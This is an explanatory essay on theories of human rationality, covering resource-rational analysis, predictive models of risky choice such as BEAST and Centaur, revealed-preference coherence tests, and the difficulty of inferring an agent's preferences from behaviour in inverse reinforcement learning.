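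Lieder and Griffiths also argue that an efficient mind shouldn't put much effort into correcting a false belief that has little effect on the decisions that matter to someone's survival or rewards. They use this to explain why people understand many things less well than they think. The explanation is plausible for astronomy, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a harmful error counts against the theory only if similar errors were harmful while people were evolving or learning.

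### What would count against resource rationality

A person isn't making the best use of her resources if she uses a procedure that is both slower and less accurate than another she could run, or if she puts more time or effort into accuracy than it is worth. Researchers have found the second problem in experiments where people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right and try to earn as many points per second as possible. People look at the dots for longer than is optimal before they answer. This departs from resource rationality, but the common complaint is that people think too little.

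In experiments on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, but did what the optimal procedure would do only about 55% of the time. Both figures can be right, just as the house seller can miss the optimal price and lose little. Lieder and Griffiths grant that when many procedures work almost equally well, evolution and learning needn't settle on the best one. In that case, resource rationality roughly predicts how well people will do, but not how they will think.

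If people misvalue options to save effort, they should make fewer mistakes when more money is at stake. In recent experiments on the patterns of prospect theory, Oprea's better-paid students did make fewer, although the pattern in mirrors didn't disappear. The confusion that Bernheim and colleagues found is harder to explain as a way to save effort, because people don't misunderstand a task in order to think less. A resource-rational theorist could answer that reading instructions carefully also takes effort, but she would then need to show that saving this effort was worth more to the subjects than the money they lost.

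In one of the 25 commentaries published with *Resource-rational analysis*, Eric Mandelbaum, Isabel Won, Steven Gross and Chaz Firestone pointed out that people sometimes revise their judgements in the wrong direction. People expect the larger of two equally heavy objects to be heavier, but when they lift both, the smaller one feels heavier. Similarly, two people who disagree may both become more confident after reading the same mixed evidence. Limited resources can easily explain why somebody doesn't change her mind enough, but it is less obvious why they would make her change it the wrong way.

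Lieder and Griffiths discuss a similar effect in vision. People see an almost vertical line as further from vertical than it is, though one might expect the opposite error because vertical lines are common. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker showed that this would happen if the brain devoted more of its limited capacity to the most common orientations. So an error in the unexpected direction doesn't automatically refute the theory. Mandelbaum and his co-authors doubt that this explanation extends to weight or to disagreements about evidence, and a theorist who thinks it does has to work it out for those cases.

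In their reply to the commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths described resource-rational analysis as an advance in method. In the original article, they had called it a "methodological device" and not a new standard for judging people. But they also suggested there that psychologists should count only violations of resource rationality as biases, instead of violations of logic or probability theory, which would make it a standard. The method is useful if it leads researchers to good models of how people think, and finding that people are irrational wouldn't refute it. The claim that people are resource-rational needs evidence that their procedures are optimal given measured limits, and such evidence is still rare.

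### The earlier dispute about Bayesian models

Researchers had already argued about this problem with Bayesian models of cognition, which explain judgements as the result of using Bayes's rule to combine prior expectations with evidence. In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many of these models "just-so stories". They argued that a modeller can fit almost any result by choosing suitable expectations after seeing the data, and that few modellers check whether a theory without Bayes's rule would fit as well.

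Griffiths and three colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what the models were for. Bayesian modellers use the best solution to a problem to suggest how people might solve it, and don't need to claim that people are optimal. A general framework also makes no predictions until someone uses it to build a specific model, so critics should test specific models against specific rivals. This is reasonable, and it applies to many scientific frameworks. But if researchers publish the models that fit and revise the ones that don't, a long list of successes is weak evidence that the framework is right.

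Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis gave a more specific example of this freedom in 2013. Some Bayesian models assume that people choose the most probable answer, while others assume that people give each answer as often as it is likely to be right. If modellers pick whichever assumption fits the data, the model's success is weaker evidence for it. Resource rationality can predict in advance when people should do each. In the two-button example, this depends on how long it takes to imagine a trial and how long it takes to act. Including the time and effort of thinking in a Bayesian model therefore gives the modeller more to adjust, but it can also remove an arbitrary choice.

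A different criticism also applies to ecological rationality. In 2021, Patricia Rich, Iris van Rooij and their colleagues argued that finding a set of heuristics that suits an environment can itself be computationally intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows explosively with the size of the problem. Even the hundreds of millions of years that evolution has had may not be enough to solve such a problem. If they are right, we can't safely assume that people have well-adapted heuristics just because using them would take little computation.

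### Top-down, bottom-up or both?

Lieder and Griffiths describe their approach as both top-down and bottom-up. The rule of maximising utility minus a penalty for the mental resources used comes from a theory of rationality, while the mind's limits and available procedures should come from studying the mind. The top-down part is much weaker than Davidson's or Korsgaard's, because nobody has to be resource-rational to count as an agent. Someone who looks at the dots for too long is still an agent trying to earn points.

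Simon's theory is closer to the bottom-up approach. He took satisficing from how people seem to choose, and he didn't require the aspiration level to be optimal. But his agent still tries to do well by her own standards, and Simon thought comparing two ways of deciding would usually require a broader standard of rationality that covers both. Gigerenzer and his colleagues also begin with simple procedures that people might use, but the norm they judge them by is success in the world rather than coherence. Someone who uses take-the-best can have intransitive preferences in some versions of a problem and still be right more often than someone whose judgements are perfectly consistent.

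## Which models predict behaviour better?

A theory can be wrong about how people think and still predict what they do. The economist Milton Friedman used this point to defend rational models in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). An expert billiards player makes his shots as if he could measure the angles by eye and solve the equations for the paths of the balls. He can't, but the equations predict his shots well, because a player who kept missing wouldn't be an expert. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they maximised profit. Few managers do the calculations in economics textbooks, but firms whose decisions fall far short of maximising profit tend to go out of business. He concluded that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

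Practice pushes the player's behaviour towards the optimum, and competition pushes the firm's. Somebody who overpays for her gym may face neither pressure. She gets little practice at choosing contracts, and competition doesn't drive her out of the market when she chooses badly.

How much realism matters also depends on what we want to predict. An economist who wants to know whether a tax will reduce coffee sales may not need to know how people choose their drinks, but a psychologist who studies choice wants to predict the choice itself. Most people's choices in Allais's problem contradict expected utility theory, so the theory fails Friedman's own test of predictive accuracy there.

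### Buyers and traders who choose at random

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker showed that a market can look rational even if none of its buyers are rational. Suppose many buyers each have $100 to spend on coffee and tea, which both cost $1 a packet. They choose at random, with every way of spending the $100 equally likely, so on average they buy 50 packets of each. If coffee goes up to $2, nobody can buy more than 50 packets of it, and the average falls to 25.

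Part of this fall happens because the higher price makes the buyers poorer. To remove that effect, Becker imagined giving them enough money to afford their old average purchase, which now costs $150. They can then buy at most 75 packets of coffee, so they buy 37.5 on average, still below 50. Their average for tea rises to 75. Demand for coffee falls as its price rises, as textbooks predict, although no buyer cares about the price. Becker reached a similar result for buyers who stick to their habits until they can no longer afford them.

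The fact that demand falls as price rises is therefore no evidence that individuals are rational. But the random model fails on more detailed predictions, because it implies that buyers on average spend the same amount on each good, whatever the prices. Real households spend far more on rent than on salt, and we need to know something about what they want to explain that.

In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder wrote computer programs that traded at random prices in an auction where buyers and sellers bid at the same time. Each buyer had a private value for the goods and each seller a private cost. One group of programs could bid any price, while the other couldn't trade at a loss. Across five markets, the second group achieved nearly 99% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. The first group did much worse, and in one market achieved less than half.

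The random traders did so well because the total gain depends on who trades, not on the price. If a buyer who values something at $10 buys it from a seller whose cost is $4, they gain $6 between them, and the price only determines how they split it. Each buyer bids randomly up to the value they place on the goods, so one who values them at $10 is more likely to get them than one who values them at $5, although neither is trying to outbid the other.

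These markets were efficient because of the auction's rules and the ban on losses, which supplies a little of the rationality the traders lack. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten found in 1997 that with other patterns of supply and demand, random traders' average prices could be far from the level economic theory predicts. Even when random and human traders achieve the same total gain, they behave differently, which we can see only by looking at individual traders' bids. A random trader may bid $1 for something and then $9 for the same thing a moment later.

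### Testing one person's choices for coherence

Economists can test whether a person's purchases are consistent without knowing what she likes. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that if someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought. If she later buys the other bundle when she could have afforded the first, her choices conflict.

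Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a woman buys one apple and two pears for $5. She could have had two apples and one pear for $4. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear for $5, though one apple and two pears would have cost $4. Each week she turned down the cheaper bundle, which she bought in the other week. If her tastes haven't changed and she prefers more fruit to less, no ranking of the bundles can explain both purchases.

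Conflicts can also run through a longer chain of purchases, as in the money pump. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a buyer could have been maximising some utility function if and only if their purchases contain no such conflict. He later proposed an index of how serious the conflicts are, calculated by shrinking all of the buyer's budgets by the same proportion until the conflicts disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle cost $4 and she spent $5, so the conflict disappears when her budgets shrink to 4/5 of their size, which gives an index of 0.8. Perfectly coherent choices would score 1.

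Passing such a test may mean very little. Suppose one of Becker's random buyers had $5 to spend at each of these pairs of prices and could buy fractions of a fruit. Her choices would conflict only if she bought fewer than 1⅔ apples in the first week and fewer than 1⅔ pears in the second. Each has a one-in-three chance, so she would pass eight times out of nine. A good test uses many budgets, with prices that vary enough for random buyers to contradict themselves.

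Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman ran a test of this kind on 1,182 Dutch adults for *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The average index was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the conflicts. Men, younger people, and people with more education or higher incomes were more coherent on average. Among people with similar incomes and education, those with an index one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth on average.

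The index therefore helps predict what happens outside the laboratory, but this doesn't show that coherence makes people rich. People who are careful with numbers may both save more and contradict themselves less. Coherent choices can also be foolish. Someone who puts her whole budget into the first account in every round never contradicts herself, but when the second account is cheaper, she could have had a larger prize with the same probability by choosing it instead.

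Even a perfect score shows only that some utility function fits the choices a person has already made. To predict her next choice, we need to know more about that function. Researchers have compared theories by testing how well each predicts choices it wasn't fitted to.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Most experiments on risky choice have used a few dozen problems, which their designers often picked to make one theory fail. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues wanted a broader sample for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They used choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 computer-generated pairs of gambles, and analysed the 9,831 that suited their purpose. About 16 online workers saw each pair, and each worker chose between the two gambles five times and saw the results.

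Theorists usually propose a formula for utility and then estimate a few numbers in it. Peterson and colleagues kept the structure of each theory but used a neural network, a flexible statistical model with many adjustable numbers, to find the curves that fitted best. For expected utility theory, they fitted a curve that turned payoffs into utilities. For prospect theory, they also fitted a curve that turned probabilities into decision weights. They compared these models with a network that could combine all the numbers in both gambles in any way. The table shows how often each model predicted the option that most people chose, in problems that weren't used to fit it.

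| Model | What it could learn from the data | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One curve for payoffs | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | One curve for payoffs and one for probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use them | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Any relationship between the gambles and the choice | 84.8% |

Prospect theory predicted choices correctly in only nine more problems per thousand than expected utility theory. In a broad sample of gambles, one option is often clearly better, so the two theories rarely disagree. The Allais problem is informative because it is one of the unusual cases where they make different predictions.

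The expected utility model that succeeded here allowed for random errors, and its best curve treated gains and losses differently, as prospect theory does. It used the same formula as the normative model, but to describe behaviour, so its success doesn't show that the workers were rational.

Both theories value each gamble separately, and dropping this assumption brought the largest improvement. Peterson and colleagues then looked for a simpler model in which a gamble's value could still depend on the other gamble. Their mixture of theories has two curves for payoffs and two for probabilities, and blends them according to the pair of gambles a person faces. One of the payoff curves showed loss aversion, and one of the probability curves gave too much weight to small chances. People therefore seem to follow prospect theory more closely in some problems than in others. A problem's highest and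 lowest payoffs, and how much its payoffs varied, best predicted which payoff curve fitted it. This is consistent with Walasek and Stewart's finding that loss aversion depends on the range of sums people see.

### Online workers and laboratory students

A model that does well on new problems can still fail with new people. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained networks on choices13k and on a smaller set of laboratory data from Israel, then tested them on both. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting the share of people who would choose an option.

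| Network trained on | Error on new laboratory problems | Error on new online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory data | 7 points | 17 points |
| Online data | 14 points | 11 points |

The network trained on the larger data set did not predict the laboratory choices well, which suggests that the larger data set did not simply contain more information about human choice. When one gamble was better than the other in every respect, the online workers' choices were closer to an even split than the laboratory choices were, and Thomas and colleagues suspected that some workers were guessing.

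Suppose 30% of online workers pick at random and 90% of the rest choose the better gamble. The share of all workers who choose it will be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. A modeller who doesn't allow for guessing will underestimate how much people care about the difference between the gambles. When Thomas and colleagues added guessing and other random errors to the network trained on laboratory data, its typical prediction error on the online problems fell from 17 points to 12. They estimate that this noise explains more than half of the discrepancy between the two data sets.

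In the earlier comparison, Peterson and colleagues' best network had some of its largest advantages over the simpler theories on pairs in which one gamble is plainly better. Their mixture of theories assumes a fixed probability of choosing the worse option in such pairs, so part of its success may come from predicting how often online workers don't pay attention. A shop that sells to hurried customers might want a model to predict this, but we learn little from it about how people weigh risks. Simonsohn made a similar point about the random answers in Oprea's experiment.

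### BEAST and its descendants

Ido Erev and his colleagues took a different approach with a model called BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. As Agassi and Plonsky (2024) explain in *Beyond analytic bounds*, it has no curves for payoffs or probabilities. A person compares the average payoffs of two gambles, then imagines a few outcomes of each and adds the average difference between those. Each time she imagines an outcome, she does one of four things:

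- She follows the stated probabilities.
- She treats all the possible payoffs as equally likely.
- She thinks only of the worst payoff.
- She notices only whether she would win or lose, not how much.

Suppose someone can have $3 for sure or a 10% chance of $25, and imagines only one outcome of the gamble before choosing. The gamble pays 50 cents less on average, so, ignoring random error, she takes it only if she imagines winning. If she follows the stated probabilities, she takes the gamble one time in ten. If she treats $25 and nothing as equally likely, she takes it half the time, which could look as if she overweighted a small probability. If she thinks only of the worst payoff, she always takes the $3. The model also assumes that she imagines both options with similar luck, so she anticipates regretting the one she turns down.

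BEAST did well in a prediction contest in 2015, and its developers helped organise another in 2018. The entrants had data on 210 problems and had to predict people's choices in 60 new ones, which the organisers revealed only after the deadline. The winning entry, BEAST-GB, was a machine-learning algorithm that used BEAST's predictions and its psychological assumptions as inputs. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, an expanded version of their 2019 preprint of the same title.

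The organisers scored each model by how many people one would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. In the preprint, BEAST-GB came first with a score of about 24 people. A modified version of BEAST without any machine learning came second with about 23, which was not a significant difference. The only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth, with about 15.

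The organisers also compared BEAST with older theories on 48 problems in which people knew all the probabilities and hadn't yet seen any results.

| Model | Typical error | People one would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 10 points | 15.2 |
| Prospect theory with random errors | 14 points | 7.2 |
| Prospect theory without random errors | 37 points | 1.0 |
| Priority heuristic | 49 points | 0.6 |

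According to the priority heuristic, which Gigerenzer helped to develop, people compare the worst payoffs first and consider other features only if those are too similar. Like prospect theory without random errors, it implies that everyone who faces the same pair of gambles will make the same choice. If 70% of people choose one gamble, such a model is off by at least 30 percentage points. Allowing for random errors reduced prospect theory's typical prediction error by 23 points, and BEAST's was only four points lower than that. To predict what a group will do, a theorist therefore needs a good account of people's random errors at least as much as a good account of their tastes.

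### Whose gambles, and which people?

BEAST's advantage over prospect theory depends on how researchers chose the gambles. In 2022, Lisheng He, Pantelis Analytis and Sudeep Bhatia compared 58 models on data from many published experiments, and a version of prospect theory predicted best. They left out BEAST because its predictions have to be simulated and can't be written as a formula. Agassi and Plonsky repeated the comparison with BEAST and a more flexible version of it. The flexible version came fifth on gambles with both gains and losses and tenth on gambles with only gains. But it beat all 58 models on the two data sets in which researchers had picked every gamble at random. Prospect theory did better where researchers had designed the gambles by hand, often to produce a particular effect.

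The ranking also depended on whether the models had data on the people whose choices they predicted. He and his colleagues had used some of each person's choices to predict the rest. When Agassi and Plonsky used the models to predict the choices of new people, the original BEAST rose into the top three for gambles with both gains and losses, and its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the best version of prospect theory.

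Plonsky and colleagues used most of the same data to test how BEAST-GB performs when BEAST predicts badly. They scored models on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for the best prediction possible given the limited number of participants in each experiment. BEAST with its original settings scored 36%, the best version of prospect theory 93.8% and BEAST-GB 94.8%. BEAST was often far off about how many people would choose a gamble, but it ranked the problems in roughly the right order, and the algorithm could correct for the remaining errors.

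They also trained BEAST-GB on 14 experiments and had it predict a fifteenth, where it scored 85% on average. On problems that had appeared in more than one experiment, its mean squared error was 10% lower than if one had used people's earlier choices as the prediction. People in different experiments answer the same question somewhat differently, so a model that combines evidence from many problems can predict choices better than a single earlier result.

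Predicting what a particular person will choose is much harder. In a separate part of the 2018 contest, entrants had to predict how each of 30 people would choose in five problems. They had those people's choices in 25 other problems, as well as other people's choices in the same five. None of the 12 entries did better than assuming that each person would choose as the average person did. Estimating someone's attitudes to risk and loss may therefore not improve predictions of what she will do next, though people may still differ in ways that 25 problems are too few to reveal.

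### Beyond numerical gambles

People rarely know the exact payoffs and probabilities of their options. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025), people chose between gambles described in words. In one problem, the first option paid 1 for sure, and the second paid 5 with a probability of 23% and 2 otherwise. Anyone who sees these numbers should take the second. But the first was praised for its consistency and the second was described as suiting risk-takers, so choosing the first was reasonable from the descriptions alone.

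Marantz and Plonsky trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 900 such problems and tested it on another 100. It predicted the majority's choice in 87% of them, and its typical error was 11 points, compared with about 20 points for a model that used features based on BEAST. However, BEAST-GB did better than GPT-4o with numerical gambles. GPT-4o may have had an advantage with the verbal problems, because a language model had written the descriptions.

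Choices in games also depend on what other people will do. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. As with gambles, a neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories. The researchers used it to develop a simpler model that people could understand.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a model built to predict behaviour across many tasks. Its developers further trained an existing language model on written records of psychology experiments. According to their preprint, *Centaur*, the records covered 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices on problems of decision-making, memory and learning. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did.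 The developers also reported that it could predict behaviour when they changed the story or structure of a task, and in entirely new kinds of task.

Critics doubted that this made Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people typically manage about seven. They could also prompt it to give a reaction time of one millisecond, which is impossible for a human. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose a particular option. Centaur often still predicted the answers people had given to the original task, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the records instead of understanding the task.

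Centaur also receives a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. Those choices are legitimate evidence, but someone who keeps pressing the same button is easy to predict without any theory of why she does it. When Sabrina Namazova and her colleagues ran Centaur through experiments with its own earlier choices in place of a person's, its behaviour differed systematically from that of human participants.

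Centaur's developers could reply that a model needn't resemble people in every respect to be useful, and that they meant it to help psychologists find better theories. That is a reasonable aim, and Friedman would not have objected to a model that predicts well for the wrong reasons. But a model that relies on patterns in old experiments will fail when the patterns change, which weakens the claim that Centaur will predict behaviour in new situations.

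### What accurate prediction leaves open

More flexible models have an unfair advantage if researchers test them on the data they were fitted to, as the forecasts of coffee sales illustrated. All of these contests avoided this by testing models on new problems. Even then, a model may be more accurate because it is more flexible, not because it has a better theory of choice. On choices13k, BEAST-GB had a typical error of about 9.2 points, compared with 10.6 for Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained network. When Plonsky and colleagues removed everything that came from BEAST's psychology, leaving only simple information such as the difference in average payoffs, the typical error rose to just 9.6. Most of the 1.4-point improvement over the network therefore came from the algorithm and those simple features, while the psychology contributed about 0.4 points.

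Models with very different assumptions can also make almost equally good predictions. He and his colleagues had found that all the best models in their comparison transformed both payoffs and probabilities, and concluded that both transformations were key to predicting risky choices. The flexible version of BEAST uses neither and predicted almost as well. We can't tell from these results whether a woman who buys a lottery ticket overweights her small chance of winning or just finds it easy to picture herself winning. Asking her to draw many outcomes before she chooses might help, because the draws should change her choice more if it would otherwise depend on the few outcomes she imagines.

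Turning an accurate model into an understandable one can be hard in itself. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) illustrate this in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* with a result from computer science. Suppose a man buys a car if it has enough of the features that matter to him. A simple explanation of his choices would list those features and give the number he requires. With 30 features there are over a billion possible lists, and computer scientists know of no method that always finds the right one quickly as the number of features grows. If each feature can instead have any weight, such as 0.37 for being electric and 1.2 for being white, a computer can quickly find weights that predict his choices well, but we can't tell from them which features he actually considers. This result concerns the worst cases, so psychologists may still find simple explanations of real choices,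 as Peterson and colleagues did with their mixture of theories.

An explanation is most useful when something is about to change. In 1992, the philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's advice to buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the bonnet. The test drive would be enough if all our later journeys were like it, but they won't be, so we check the engine too.

The manager of a health club can likewise predict next month's attendance from last month's as long as the club stays the same. Suppose she plans to send all members a record of their visits and what each visit cost them. If they chose the monthly contract because they overestimated how often they would go, many should switch to the ten-visit pass. If they chose it to push themselves into going, or because they enjoy being members, most should keep it. These explanations fit last year's attendance figures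 equally well, so she can't use those figures to find out which is right.

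## Can an agent's aims be inferred without assuming how rational it is?

The health club manager's problem is a general one. Davidson faced it when he tried to separate belief from desire, and machine learning researchers have stated it formally enough to prove results about it. In their model, an observer sees only an agent's behaviour, which a planner produces from a reward function. The reward function describes what the agent wants by assigning a value to each action in each situation. The planner is the procedure, rational or biased, that turns those values into behaviour.

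### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward function and a computer program learns by trial and error how to earn as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the first methods in 2000. A program can imitate someone without this estimate, but the estimate helps when circumstances change. If a commuter's usual bridge closes, a program that has inferred that she wants to avoid motorways and arrive by nine can look for another route, while one that has only copied her usual route can't help.

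Any such method needs an assumption about the planner. The simplest is that people always choose the best action, but then a single mistake would refute every sensible reward function. Most researchers instead assume Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better actions more often:

P(a) is proportional to exp(βU(a))

Here U(a) is the utility of action a, including its later consequences, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. Her errors are random, with no bias towards a particular wrong option.

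Suppose a woman passes a table with chocolate and fruit every afternoon, and takes the chocolate nine times in ten. Dividing one probability by the other gives

exp(β × (U(chocolate) − U(fruit))) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

U(chocolate) − U(fruit) = ln 9 / β ≈ 2.2 / β

The difference in utility is 2.2 if β is 1 and 1.1 if β is 2. This ambiguity matters little, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. For any positive β, her choices imply that she prefers chocolate.

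Now suppose that she has weak self-control, and that seeing the chocolate adds a temptation of t to its pull without making it any better for her. Her choices then imply that

U(chocolate) − U(fruit) = ln 9 / β − t

If β is 1 and t is 3, the difference is −0.8, so she prefers fruit. Both models predict that she will take the chocolate nine times in ten, so watching her make more choices at the table would not tell us which is right.

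We might learn more by asking her to order her snacks a week ahead, when there is no chocolate in front of her. If temptation explains her behaviour, she should order fruit about 69% of the time, and if it doesn't, only 10%. But to conclude anything from her orders, we have to assume that nothing distorts them either. She may order fruit because she likes to think of herself as someone who eats it.

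### Any behaviour fits any aim

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone can't determine what a person wants, even if the observer knows what that person would do in every possible situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. What the woman at the snack table does is therefore consistent with her wanting chocolate, wanting fruit, or wanting to starve.

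This ambiguity differs from two that researchers already knew about. One is that the unit of utility is arbitrary. The other arises when we see someone in too few situations, and if the person is rational, we can remove it by observing them in more. Observing more situations doesn't help when we don't know how rational the person is.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any behaviour. They call these explanations degenerate because each puts all the information about the behaviour into either the planner or the reward function.

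| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards | 0 for every action | She wants nothing |
| Greedy maximiser: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
| Greedy minimiser: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |

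A helper who acted on the wrong reward function could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without an assumption about the planner, any plan the helper adopts might turn out badly. For some reward function that fits the person's behaviour, the plan would fall short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst possible plan could.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest. This preference seems like it should rule out contrived planners, such as one that ignores all rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea with a standard measure of something's complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

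Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. Each degenerate explanation consists of that description plus a line or two of code, for instance "give 1 for the action she takes and 0 for the rest". So all three are about as short as an explanation can be.
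3. An explanation that people would find reasonable needs further information, because it has to specify how biased she is in every situation. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for chocolate, and why it changes what she would pay for wine less. So it is longer.

They prove the first two steps for a computer language in which the basic operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single character, but only by building the answer into it. They conjecture the third step, citing as evidence the number and variety of known biases and the long failure to find a simple method for separating people's aims from their mistakes.

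One could object to the third step, because the shortest description of someone's behaviour might well be in terms of what she wants and how she errs. For example, "She likes sweet things but tries to lose weight" summarises many of her choices about food. If so, the third step fails and the reasonable explanation is about as short as the degenerate ones. But by the first step it can't be much shorter, so a preference for simplicity still wouldn't select it.

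Another problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we take any explanation we find reasonable, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows only slightly. We therefore can't use simplicity even to distinguish a woman who wants to be healthy and sometimes fails from one who wants to be ill and fails much more often.

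Other definitions of simplicity do no better. If we limit only the complexity of the reward function, the indifferent planner passes, since all its rewards are zero. If we limit only the complexity of the planner, the greedy maximiser passes. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude both, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy maximiser in others.

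Looking inside the agent might help more. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in with a very strong hand, although Bob has been betting confidently. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Opposite rewards would therefore explain the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it stayed in when those chances were good or bad.

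This works only if names in the code such as "chance of winning" mean what they seem to mean, and a brain has no such labels. We could also watch Alice in a hand where she has seen Bob's cards. In practice this would probably convince us, but only because we would assume that she wants the same things in both hands and isn't trying to do the opposite.

### Assumptions that observation can't supply

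Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, meaning that they concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we can't derive them from observation alone. They compare their result to Hume's claim that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what a woman wants from the snack table seems to be a fact about her. But we still need a standard for deciding which of her impulses to count as wants and which as failures of self-control.

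Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples of such assumptions. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. A third is that an idealised version of someone's preferences should leave out her unconscious prejudices. Many of these assumptions seem too obvious to mention, so programmers may build them in without noticing, for instance when they correct an "obvious" error in the data. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand.

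People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The proof applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Perhaps a program could learn those assumptions from human judgements instead of from behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite several reasons to doubt that there is one set of judgements to learn. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in Allais's problem were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their own values. A program that learned from such judgements would also learn something about who made them and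 how the questions were asked.

These disagreements matter less for the degenerate explanations than for ordinary ones. People in any culture would reject the idea that someone who eats breakfast every day wants to starve and always does the opposite of what she wants. Relying on shared judgement rules out the most absurd explanations, which removes much of the danger. It is less useful at the snack table, where one sensible observer may attribute a choice to weak will and another to a fondness for chocolate. And if everyone made the same mistake about other people's aims, their agreement would hide it.

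### Temptation and false beliefs

Researchers who want to infer aims from biased behaviour usually start by listing the biases they consider likely. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) chose two departures from rationality for their simulated agents, which could have false beliefs and could value the future in a way that leads them to abandon their plans.

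The second is hyperbolic discounting. A reward that arrives after a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and d is in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

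Evans and colleagues put such agents on a small map with two doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. Suppose a doughnut gives Alice 6 units of pleasure when she eats it and 4 units of displeasure one step later, while a meal at the café gives her 2 units of pleasure at once and another 2 one step later. The café meal is better in total, by 4 units to 2. When Alice is ten steps from the doughnut shop and thirteen from the café, with k = 1, she values the doughnut at 0.21 and the café meal at 0.28, so she sets off for the café. But when she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, she values the doughnut at 4 and the café meal, still three steps away, at only 0.9, so she goes in.

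Alice is naive because she expected her future self to keep to the plan. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A Boltzmann model would treat Alice's walk as a random error, since someone who wanted a doughnut could have gone straight to a nearer shop.

To infer what kind of agent would take a given route, Evans and colleagues defined a large set of possible agents with different preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and amounts of random error. They then used Bayes's rule to give more weight to the agents that were more likely to take the observed route. Alice's walk suggests that she either makes a lot of random errors or is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. Beth's detour is more ambiguous. If the noodle shop on her way is closed, she may have been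 avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

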